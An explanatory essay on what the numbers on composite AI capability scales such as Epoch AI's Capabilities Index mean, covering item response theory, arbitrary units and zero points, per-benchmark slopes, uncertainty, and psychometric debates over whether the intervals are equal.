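# What the Numbers on Composite AI Capability Scales Mean: Units and Anchor Points

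## What is a composite capability scale, and what is arbitrary about its numbers?

A composite capability scale gives each AI model a single number that sums up its results on many benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score on it is usually the share of tasks it completes correctly. Several organisations publish such scales. The research organisation Epoch AI computes one of them, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview* of the index.

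Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126 on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* in October, put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and a little below the joint leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Forecasters extrapolate the trend in these scores, and other analysts check it for signs that progress is speeding up. Both uses depend on what the 40-point gap between GPT-4 and Argon measures.

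### Why one benchmark is not enough

A benchmark separates models only while it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Epoch AI explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0% on a test that is too hard, and good and extremely good models both score 100% on one that is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, gives examples. OpenAI's first GPT model and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns. A benchmark is saturated once the best models crowd together near the top, and most benchmarks now saturate within years or even months of release.

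No single benchmark can track progress from GPT-4 to the models of 2026. A plain average over many benchmarks is also a problem, because hardly any model has a score on all of them. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four in five were missing. They therefore estimated the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, on one scale.

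### Odds, logits and the formula

The estimate uses odds rather than percentages. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 80% of the tasks has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Chance of success | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

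Going from 50% to 80% adds 30 percentage points and 1.39 logits. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 percentage points, but the odds rise elevenfold and the logit goes up by 2.40. Unlike percentages, logits have no upper or lower limit, so they suit a scale that has to continue after its older benchmarks have saturated.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

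score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns a logit back into a percentage. Capability is a property of the model, and Epoch AI publishes it as the ECI. Difficulty is a property of the benchmark, measured in the same units, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, also a property of the benchmark, sets how many logits each unit of capability adds. Plotting the expected score against capability gives an S-shaped response curve that is nearly flat at both ends and steepest around a score of 50%.

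Epoch AI uses WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) as an illustration. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 is 4.6 points above both difficulties. Its expected score is 59% on WeirdML (0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37 logits) and 72% on ARC-AGI (0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97 logits). Difficulty matters just as much in practice. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini has a capability of 144.1, and its mathematics scores range from 87% on a mock version of a school competition to 20% on FrontierMath.

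The formula comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that places test-takers and questions on one scale, so that examiners can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI applies it to whole benchmarks rather than single questions, because question-level results are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues concede that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count double, even though every model's answers would be the same.

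Models that have taken more than one benchmark link the benchmarks into a single scale. Suppose that model A scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one, and that both slopes are 1. A score of 12% is a logit of about −2, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder than the old. If model B scores 50% on the new benchmark but was never run on the old one, its capability must be 2 units above A's, and the formula predicts that it would have scored about 88% on the old benchmark. Real data contain many such links, and they don't agree perfectly, so Ho and colleagues searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to all the observed scores at once. Epoch AI has since moved the public index to a Bayesian version of the calculation, which yields a range of plausible values for each quantity. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified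 uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change.

A composite scale assumes that one number is enough to describe a model's capability, and Ho and colleagues say outright that it isn't. Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their single number predicts, and worse on one that involves images. Still, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains on average 81% of the variation between models (an R² of 0.81). That is a decent fit for such a crude assumption, which is probably why the approach caught on.

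### The two free constants

Even a perfect fit would leave two things open. The formula contains capability and difficulty only as a difference, so anyone may add the same constant to every capability and every difficulty without changing a single predicted score. One may also divide all capabilities and difficulties by some number k, provided that one multiplies all slopes by k:

(k × slope) × (capability/k − difficulty/k) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

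Suppose we subtract 100 from both the WeirdML difficulty and the model's capability, then divide by 10. The difficulty goes from 145.4 to 4.54, the model goes from 150 to 5.0, and the slope becomes 0.8. The product is 0.8 × 0.46, or 0.37 logits, so the expected score is still 59%. (A negative k would also work mathematically, but it would turn the scale upside down, and the convention that slopes are positive rules it out.) We can't use more test data to choose between these numberings, because they all predict the same results, so somebody has to pick a zero and a unit.

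Ho and colleagues chose the WinoGrande benchmark and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Zero on their scale is therefore the midpoint of WinoGrande's response curve, and one unit is the gain in capability that adds one logit on WinoGrande. GPT-5 scores 2.65, and they note that it is unclear what such a number means.

Epoch AI uses two models to set the scale of its public index. It first computes raw capability scores, using a technical convention under which the difficulties add up to zero and the slopes have a geometric mean of 1. It then shifts and stretches the raw scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Ho and colleagues' values allow a rough check. They put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of 0.84, so one point should equal 0.042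 of their units. The table converts a few of their other values on that basis and compares them with the ECI figures that Epoch AI has published.

| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to points | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129.0 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.8 |
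| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The two sets of figures come from different editions of the data, so small disagreements are expected. Apart from those, 2.51 and 146.7 are the same estimate of o3's capability on two scales, much as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature.

Epoch AI pins the scores of two models, so those two have no margin of error, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Its table gives GPT-4 a range from 120.8 to 130.1 and lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.00 with no range. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability is still uncertain, but that uncertainty is included in the other models' intervals.

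The pins also don't keep the other scores from changing. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so new results can slightly change the scores of models whose own results haven't changed. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the October newsletter put it at 166. That difference is about as large as Astra's lead over Fable in Lee's post. Smaller technical choices also affect the scores. The logit of a perfect score is infinite, and the Bayesian version can't accept scores of exactly 0% or 100% either, so Epoch AI first replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) objects that the results depend on that replacement.

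### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Arbitrary zeros and units are common in science and often harmless. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose. On an ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, only the order is meaningful, so any rescaling that preserves order is allowed, even one that stretches some gaps and shrinks others. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, so the only permitted changes are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too and the only permitted change is multiplying by a positive constant, as in converting inches to feet.

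Temperature shows the difference between the last two. The gaps from 10°C to 20°C and from 20°C to 30°C are equal, and they remain equal in Fahrenheit, at 18 degrees each. The ratio between two temperatures does change, since 20 is twice 10 but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios are meaningful only on a scale that starts from absolute zero, where 20°C is about 3.5% above 10°C.

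The ECI's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so ratios of ECI values are meaningless. GPT-5's 150 is 15% more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but the same two models differ by 46% in the paper's numbering, and neither percentage describes anything about them. The ratio of two gaps, however, is the same in either numbering. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whether measured as 0.21 against 0.84 in the paper's values or as 5 points against 20 after conversion.

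That makes the ECI an interval scale in form, provided the formula is right. Epoch AI also says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. This is open to dispute because Epoch AI assumed the S-shaped curve rather than finding it in the data. Truong and Koyejo (2025) point out in *AI Measurement Science* that people trust the height of a mercury column because they understand how mercury expands with heat. AI benchmarks often give a reading without any comparable understanding behind it.

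### Averages, Elo ratings and time horizons

At least three other kinds of number appear in the same discussions, and their units are unrelated to ECI points. The Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis is a weighted average. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 gets 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories and 26.0 overall. Such an average can't go above 100, whereas the ECI has no ceiling. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, a score that can't go on the same chart as an ECI of 166. The index isn't purely an average of percentages, because one component, with 15% of the weight, is an Elo rating. Elo ratings are computed from wins and losses, and the gap between two players'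 ratings predicts the result of a game. Artificial Analysis also chose the constants for this component. It fixes GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1000, subtracts 500 from every rating and divides by 2,000, so GPT-5.5 (medium) contributes as if it had scored 25%.

The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. Stevens classes periods of time as measurable on a ratio scale, so a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task, but a model with a two-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as capable as a model with a one-hour horizon.

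### Differences, ratios and trends

People rarely quote these numbers on their own. Ho and colleagues find that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, which would be roughly 13 ECI points, and they project this trend three years ahead. According to Epoch AI's own guidance, the size of such a slope means nothing, though a change in it does indicate faster or slower progress. Others convert the index into working time and extrapolate that. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that the resulting forecasts dramatically overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can accomplish. These arguments depend not just on how models rank but on the size of a gap, the ratio of two rates, or a trend extrapolated beyond the data, and the question is which of these conclusions the numbers can support.

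## What does one more point mean for a model's test results?

A gap on a composite scale most directly means a difference in predicted test results. If model B is one point above model A, the formula predicts that B will score higher on every benchmark, including those B has never taken. The size of the difference depends on the slopes, which are all equal in the simplest version of item response theory.

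### The simplest case: one slope for every question

That version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Every question has a slope of 1, so a test-taker's logit on a question is just ability minus difficulty. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so one more unit of ability adds 1 to the logit on every question and multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

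Take a student with an 80% chance on an easy question and a 20% chance on a hard one. Her odds are 4 and 0.25. With one more unit of ability they become 10.9 and 0.68, which are chances of 92% and 40%. She gains 12 percentage points on one question and 20 on the other, but the odds grow by the same factor on both, and on any other question that fits the model. One sentence is therefore enough to explain a Rasch unit. (It explains the unit in terms of odds. Whether equal steps are also equal amounts of ability is a separate dispute, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* traces the spacing of ECI values to modelling assumptions.)

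### On the ECI, each benchmark has its own exchange rate

The effect of one more ECI point depends on the benchmark, because the benchmarks have different slopes. One point adds 0.08 logits on WeirdML, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.08, and 0.21 logits on ARC-AGI, which multiplies them by 1.23. According to Epoch AI, a model must gain about 35 points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

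Those two slopes come from the fit itself. For two well-known mathematics benchmarks, readers can work out a rough slope by hand from Epoch AI's table of models' capabilities and scores. The table uses an older edition of the index, which put o3 (high) at 144.3, while the September 2026 edition lists o3 at 147.1.

On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school competition, GPT-4.5 scores 38% at 136.5 points and o3 (high), 7.8 points higher, scores 84%. The odds of a correct answer rise 8.6-fold, from 0.61 to 5.25, or by a factor of about 1.32 per point. On FrontierMath, GPT-4.1 scores 6% at 136.3 points and GPT-5 (high) scores 27% at 149.6. The odds rise 5.8-fold over 13.4 points, or by a factor of about 1.14 per point.

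| Benchmark | Origin of the slope | Odds multiplied per point by | A score of 50% becomes | A score of 5% becomes | Points from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | Epoch AI's fit | 1.08 | 52.0% | 5.4% | 35 |
| FrontierMath | two models, by hand | 1.14 | 53.3% | 5.7% | 21 |
| ARC-AGI | Epoch AI's fit | 1.23 | 55.2% | 6.1% | 13 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | two models, by hand | 1.32 | 56.9% | 6.5% | 10 |

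One more point adds between 2 and 7 percentage points to a model's test score in the middle of a response curve, and around 1 percentage point or less near the floor.

The two hand estimates are sensitive to the choice of models. On OTIS Mock AIME, GPT-4.1 scores 38% and GPT-5 (high) scores 91%. Using this pair, the same one used for FrontierMath, lowers the factor from 1.32 to 1.23. The difference compounds, so over ten points the odds would rise 16-fold at the higher rate and 8-fold at the lower. The fitted slopes are more reliable because two models are too few to determine a curve well.

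### From raw units to index points

The unit of Ho and colleagues' original scale resembles Rasch's, but only on WinoGrande. That benchmark has a slope of 1, so one unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer on it by 2.72. One unit is about 24 ECI points.

One ECI point therefore multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer on WinoGrande by only about 1.04. A model would have to gain 24 points, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, to raise those odds by the same factor that one Rasch unit does on every question.

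The figure of 24 applies only to the paper's units. On the raw scores behind the present public index, one unit adds one logit on a benchmark of average steepness. If the average slope were 0.13 per ECI point (the geometric mean of WeirdML's and ARC-AGI's slopes), one raw unit would be about 8 ECI points. A statement such as "the model gained half a unit" is therefore ambiguous without the name of the scale.

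### Why whole benchmarks have shallower curves than questions

In the Rasch model, one more point of capability multiplies the odds of answering any single question correctly by 2.72. The ECI is fitted to benchmark averages, and this rule can fail for an average even when it holds for every question. Suppose a benchmark consists of two Rasch questions, with difficulties of −2 and 2. A model with a capability of 0 has an 88% chance on the easy question and a 12% chance on the hard one, so its expected score is 50%. At a capability of 1, the chances are 95% and 27%, and the expected score is 61%. The odds on each question have grown 2.72-fold, but the odds computed from the average have grown only 1.57-fold.

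A benchmark has a shallower curve when its tasks vary more in difficulty, so Ho and colleagues describe the slope as controlling the spread in difficulty of a benchmark's tasks. WeirdML's slope of 0.08 may mean that its tasks range from easy to very hard, and that models solve a few more of them at a time as they become more capable. It doesn't necessarily mean that capability helps little on any given task.

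Because the estimate averages across benchmarks, a benchmark split in two also counts double. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark fits a capability of 150 and its score on another fits 140. If both benchmarks have the same slope and the same noise, the estimate will be near 145. If someone splits the first benchmark into two similar halves and enters both, the estimate rises to about 147, because two of the three entries now fit 150.

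This matters even when nobody splits a benchmark on purpose. FrontierMath already enters the index as two benchmarks, one for Tiers 1–3 and one for the harder Tier 4. Separating them is reasonable because they differ greatly in difficulty, but it also counts research-level mathematics twice. Results on individual questions would solve most of the problem, and Ho and colleagues recommend collecting them.

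### Reading a score back into test results

No single sentence covers all benchmarks, so Epoch AI publishes a chart that gives the expected score on each benchmark for the ECI value the reader picks. An early version covered three mathematics tests of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. The current version also shows the actual scores as dots behind the curves.

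The chart needs several benchmarks because one that is too easy or too hard for a model is of little use for measuring a small improvement. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, for example, scores 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 both score 0% on FrontierMath, although they score 127.5 and 134.3 in the older edition. On OTIS Mock AIME, they score 4% and 32%.

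Because benchmark scores are noisy, they locate a model less precisely near the flat ends of a benchmark's curve. Epoch AI assumes in its current model that scores scatter most around the middle of the curve and less towards 0% and 100%, and its starting guess for a typical benchmark is a standard deviation of 10 percentage points at the middle. On ARC-AGI, one ECI point changes the expected score by about 5 percentage points at mid-curve, so that scatter corresponds to about 2 ECI points. At an expected score of 5%, the scatter shrinks to 4.4 percentage points, but one ECI point changes the expected score by only about 1 percentage point, so the scatter corresponds to about 4 ECI points. On WeirdML, the scatter corresponds to 5 ECI points even at mid-curve.

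Real curves also don't necessarily run from 0% to 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, as Ho and colleagues point out. They also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had yet done well on them. The best FrontierMath score in the older table is 27%, so the chart's values for higher scores were all extrapolated.

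A more serious limit is that the curve gives an average over models. The shaded band in the early chart is a 90% confidence interval for the expected score. It shows how precisely the data determine the curve, not the range in which the next model's score will fall, and Epoch AI warns that individual models may land outside it. Six models in the table have practically equal capabilities, between 136.2 and 136.5, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME are 22%, 29%, 38%, 38%, 38% and 51%. By the slopes worked out above, the difference between 22% and 51% is as large as the effect of five or six ECI points.

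### Specialised models and "Claudiness"

Part of that scatter is noise, and part is specialisation. GPT-5 mini (medium) scores 19% on FrontierMath with a capability of 142.0, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) scores 10% with a capability of 146.2. Anyone using the index to choose between them for help with hard mathematics would have picked the model that solves about half as many problems. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field.

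Benchmarks agree quite well on the order of models, which limits how much a single number misses. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

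Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to examine how models differ beyond general capability. This technique finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. The first sum captures about half the variation and gives similar positive weights to very different benchmarks, so it amounts to general capability. The second gives positive weight to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on this second component are all Anthropic's Claude models.

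The evidence for the second component is thin. It only just exceeds what random data of the same shape would produce, and the analysis had to fill in missing scores from similar models. But it matches the misfits that Ho and colleagues found with a different method. It also complicates the unit, because the two models that define the size of an ECI point differ in their pattern of scores as well as their overall level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the five most "Claude-like" models and GPT-5 is among the five least.

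How well a one-point difference in ECI predicts results on tests that nobody has run yet depends on why the first component is so large. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that whatever raises it improves results everywhere. In that case, a higher ECI is good evidence about performance on an unfamiliar task. Alternatively, the skills may be separate, and developers may work on all of them at once because customers want them all. A higher ECI would then reflect broad training and be little help in predicting results on a task that no developer had trained for. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both cases. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

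Separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly solve this problem. Epoch AI puts them on the same scale as the general index, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as you would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch AI computes a domain index from as few as two benchmarks, so these indices can rest on very little data.

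### How American school tests described their scores

Testing organisations faced the same difficulty long before AI benchmarks existed. According to the handbook chapter *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (2026), professional standards ask these organisations to report scores in ways that help people interpret them appropriately. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, has tried several ways to do this.

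In its early days, NAEP did not report scale scores or even a simple count of correct answers. According to *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (2021), it published results for a small sample of individual questions, each with one or more interpretations. Readers could see exactly what pupils had been asked, but they could not infer from the share who got one sum right how pupils would do on all the others.

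NAEP later reported scores on a scale and tried to attach descriptions to points along it. Beaton and Allen (1992) explain the technique in *Interpreting Scales Through Scale Anchoring*. Statisticians look for questions that separate one level from the next, such as those that most pupils at 250 answer correctly and most pupils at 200 do not. They then use these questions to describe what pupils at 250 know and can do.

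Robert Forsyth objected in 1991 that the NAEP scales did not support descriptions of this kind, known as "criterion-referenced" interpretations, which state what a pupil can do rather than how the pupil compares with others. They need a well-defined body of skills that the chosen questions represent, and he argued that NAEP had no such thing. Response curves are also a problem because they rise gradually. A pupil at 290 has only a slightly lower chance of answering each question correctly than a pupil at 300, but a reader who sees "can solve problems with several steps" at 300 will assume that the pupil at 290 can't.

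Readers also wanted to translate points into school years, as in "one year's growth is about so many points". Support for comparing grades this way has varied over the decades, according to *Validity Issues Involved in Cross-Grade Statements About NAEP Results* (2012).

Epoch AI's chart avoids some of these problems. It gives an expected score on a whole benchmark instead of relying on a few selected questions, and it shows a smooth curve rather than a step at which a skill appears. Forsyth's objection still applies when someone reads "60% on FrontierMath" as "can do research mathematics". The chart supports only the first statement, because the second also requires an argument that FrontierMath's problems represent research mathematics, which no scale can provide.

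### When one point is noise

All these conversions treat the model's position on the scale as known, but it is uncertain by several points. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and o1-preview, released the same day, at 135.8, with an interval from 132.2 to 139.3. Even GPT-5.1, which is right next to the pinned GPT-5, has an interval 2.3 points wide, one of the narrowest in the table.

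Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro top the table with 162.5 points (159.3 to 165.8) and 161.7 points (159.0 to 164.9). If the errors in the two scores were independent and bell-shaped, there would be about a 61% chance that Fable 5 is really ahead, and its lead would have to grow from 0.8 to about 3.4 points for that chance to reach 90%. Assuming independence probably overstates the uncertainty in the gap. Both models were tested on many of the same benchmarks, so an error in a benchmark's difficulty or slope moves both scores in the same direction and partly cancels out in the gap. Overlapping intervals therefore don't prove that two models are equal. A better check is to repeat the fit many times on resampled data and count how often each model comes out ahead.

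A model with a slightly higher score can also do worse on individual benchmarks. In the older edition, GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium reasoning effort and 149.6 at high effort. Yet high effort did better on both mathematics benchmarks in the table, with 91% against 87% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% against 25% on FrontierMath. Either medium effort did better on other benchmarks, or the 0.4-point difference is noise.

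New data then change the scores again. Between the older edition and that of September 2026, GPT-4.5 went from 136.5 to 137.6 and GPT-4.1 from 136.3 to 137.5. Neither model has a choice of reasoning settings that could explain the change. Because the gap between them stayed within a quarter of a point, comparing the two models within either edition gives nearly the same result, but comparing scores across editions would show progress that never happened. Models don't always move together, however. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2025, rose from 134.9 to 140.6, and its old score lies outside its new 90% interval of 137.4 to 142.4.

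## Are equal steps on the scale equal amounts of capability?

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, so it expects a jump from 100 to 110 to be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. When the index came out, for example, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, a 10-point gain would take a model from a one-hour horizon to four hours, adding 3 hours, and another 10 points would take it to sixteen hours, adding 12.

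We could equally treat the time horizon as the real scale of capability and the ECI as its logarithm. Benchmark scores alone can't justify preferring the ECI's spacing.

### Lord's argument

Psychometricians met this problem in school testing. Frederic Lord (1975), in *The 'ability' scale in item characteristic curve theory*, stretched the ability scale of an item response model unevenly and lost no accuracy, because he changed the formula for the response curves to match. Exponentiating the capabilities behind the ECI is a simple example. Let C be a model's capability and D a benchmark's difficulty, and define X = e^C and Y = e^D, so that C = ln X and D = ln Y. Then:

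score = σ(slope × (C − D)) = σ(slope × (ln X − ln Y))

= X^slope / (X^slope + Y^slope)

Take a model with a capability of 2 and a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The expected score is σ(2 − 1), or 73%. The new scale takes the exponential of each number, which puts the model at 7.39 and the benchmark at 2.72, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) is again 73%. All other predictions also agree, so no benchmark result can be evidence for one scale over the other. The same is true of any order-preserving rescaling. Such a rescaling can change the ratio of two gaps, whereas changing only the zero and the unit cannot.

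X is also a natural quantity. On Ho and colleagues' scale, which takes its zero and unit from WinoGrande, X is a model's predicted odds of a correct answer on that benchmark, and C is the logarithm of those odds. Here are their values of C and X for three OpenAI models, with the predicted percentage score added.

| Scale | GPT-4o | o1 (high) | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-4o to o1 | o1 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
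| Predicted WinoGrande score | 85.4% | 90.7% | 93.4% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Capability C (log odds) | 1.77 | 2.28 | 2.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| X = e^C (odds) | 5.9 | 9.8 | 14.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The step from GPT-4o to o1 is larger than the step from o1 to GPT-5 in the paper's units, smaller in odds, and about twice as large in percentage points. All three rows describe the same fitted model, so which step was the bigger advance depends on the row chosen.

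According to the report version of *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory* (1974), Lord found in six sets of test data that harder questions tended to have steeper curves, which he called an "unpleasant situation". He removed the correlation by rescaling ability. *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* (Ballou, 2009) reproduces one version of the new scale, proportional to −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³, where θ is the original ability. Under this formula, the step from −1 to 0 on the original scale becomes 0.97, the step from 0 to 1 becomes 1.42, and the step from 1 to 2 becomes 2.05. Lord saw "no firm basis" for preferring the old scale to the new one.

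### Conjoint measurement

Length has an obvious unit because we can lay two rods end to end and compare them with a third. We can't combine two students' abilities in this way. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey published a method for such cases, called additive conjoint measurement. It applies when two factors together produce a result, and it uses differences in one factor to measure differences in the other. The best reply to Lord is based on this method.

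Suppose Anna has a 50% chance of solving an easy problem and Ben has a 50% chance of solving a hard one. Ben's lead in ability exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. If Cora has an 80% chance on the easy problem and Dan has an 80% chance on the hard one, then Dan's lead over Cora makes up for the same extra difficulty, and we can call the two leads equal. This reasoning requires only that the two people in each pair have the same chance of success, so it would still hold if another curve replaced the S-shaped one.

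On a Rasch scale with the problems at difficulties of 0 and 1, Anna is at 0, Ben at 1, Cora at 1.39 and Dan at 2.39, so Ben leads Anna by 1 and Dan leads Cora by 1. Exponentiating the scale changes these leads to 1.7 and 6.9. Ballou replies to Lord that such a rescaling is harmless only if order is all that matters, because it loses the information that the two leads offset the same difference in difficulty.

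I think this reply is strong but incomplete. Ben's new number is 2.72 times Anna's and Dan's is 2.72 times Cora's, so a reader who knew to compare ratios would lose no information. The two leads do match in the test results, but writing matching leads as equal differences is still a convention, though a natural one.

The method also needs every comparison of this kind to give the same answer, whichever questions we use. Davison, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *A Multidimensional Model to Facilitate Within Person Comparison of Attributes*, list four conditions. Single cancellation means that someone who does better than another person on one question does better on all of them, and that a question that is harder for one person is harder for everyone. Double cancellation concerns chains of comparisons. If person A does at least as well on question 2 as person B does on question 1, and B does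 at least as well on question 3 as person C does on question 2, then A must do at least as well on question 3 as C does on question 1. (Write each chance as ability minus difficulty and add the two inequalities. B and question 2 drop out, hence the name.)

The other two conditions are more technical. Solvability requires abilities and difficulties to be spread so that a match like Ben's for Anna always exists. The Archimedean condition requires that no gap be infinitely large.

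The psychologist Hubert Brogden showed in 1977 that probabilities satisfy these conditions if they follow the Rasch model, but not if they follow a model with unequal slopes. This gave Rasch's followers a strong argument that when the data fit the model, the ability scale has equal intervals, as a temperature scale does.

### Do real test results meet the conditions?

The conditions are hard to check because researchers can observe answers but not the chances behind them. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* (Student and Read, 2025) gives an invented example with a 20-question test. On one question, 72% of people who scored 9 overall answer correctly, but only 69% of those who scored 14 do. These percentages would break single cancellation if they were exact, but with a modest number of people in each group, the reversal could easily be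 chance.

Perline, Wright and Wainer made the earliest attempt to apply the conditions to the Rasch model in 1979. They examined data on 490 released prisoners and concluded that the conditions did not hold, but they made no allowance for chance. According to Davison and colleagues, later work on real tests found that some of the many possible checks succeed and others fail.

Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, improved a method of testing for equal intervals that allows for chance. The method draws thousands of small tables of three questions by three score groups. For each cell, it works out the range of values that the cancellation conditions permit, then counts how often the observed percentage falls outside that range. Even perfect Rasch data produce some violations, so the count needs a baseline. Domingue applied the method to a reading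 test designed to support equal intervals. Student and Read report that the rate of violations was more than twice the rate in simulated Rasch data of similar size.

That is the best direct evidence on the question, and it goes against the equal-interval claim even for a test that had a very good chance of satisfying it. It doesn't measure how unequal the intervals are. Domingue's (2012) dissertation, *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, found that fitting the Rasch model to certain data that don't follow it compresses the scale at low abilities. However, the resulting distortions were small in two simulations of how schools and researchers use test scores.

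The method also needs a lot of data. Domingue simulated 15,000 test-takers, while Student and Read tried smaller samples. With 1,000 people and 20 questions of similar difficulty, they found an average violation rate of 5.7% for Rasch data and 8.7% for data with widely varying slopes, a difference the method can often detect. With 250 people and 50 questions of similar difficulty, the rates were 19.9% and 20.0%. Ho and colleagues had fewer than 200 models, with most of the scores missing. A benchmark average is much less noisy than a single answer, so the comparison isn't exact, but I doubt anyone could run a convincing version of this check on the ECI's data today.

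The psychologist Joel Michell objects that psychometricians assume abilities are quantities instead of testing that hypothesis. The objection is less fair to Rasch models, which data can contradict, as Domingue's result shows. But test publishers still assert equal intervals without much support. *Evaluation of the Wechsler Individual Achievement Test-Fourth Edition as a Measurement Instrument* examines the technical manual of a popular American test, finds insufficient evidence for its claims about composite scores, and raises doubts about what some of the scores are supposed to represent.

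### Equal by whose standard?

Ballou accepts that Rasch scales could have equal intervals under strict conditions, but doubts that these are the intervals we want. He imagines a firm that rotates workers among machines and records only each pair's daily output. A measurement theorist finds that the data satisfy the conjoint conditions and gives each worker a productivity score. Then an engineer with a stopwatch finds that output is the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running, and proposes the worker's share as the measure of productivity.

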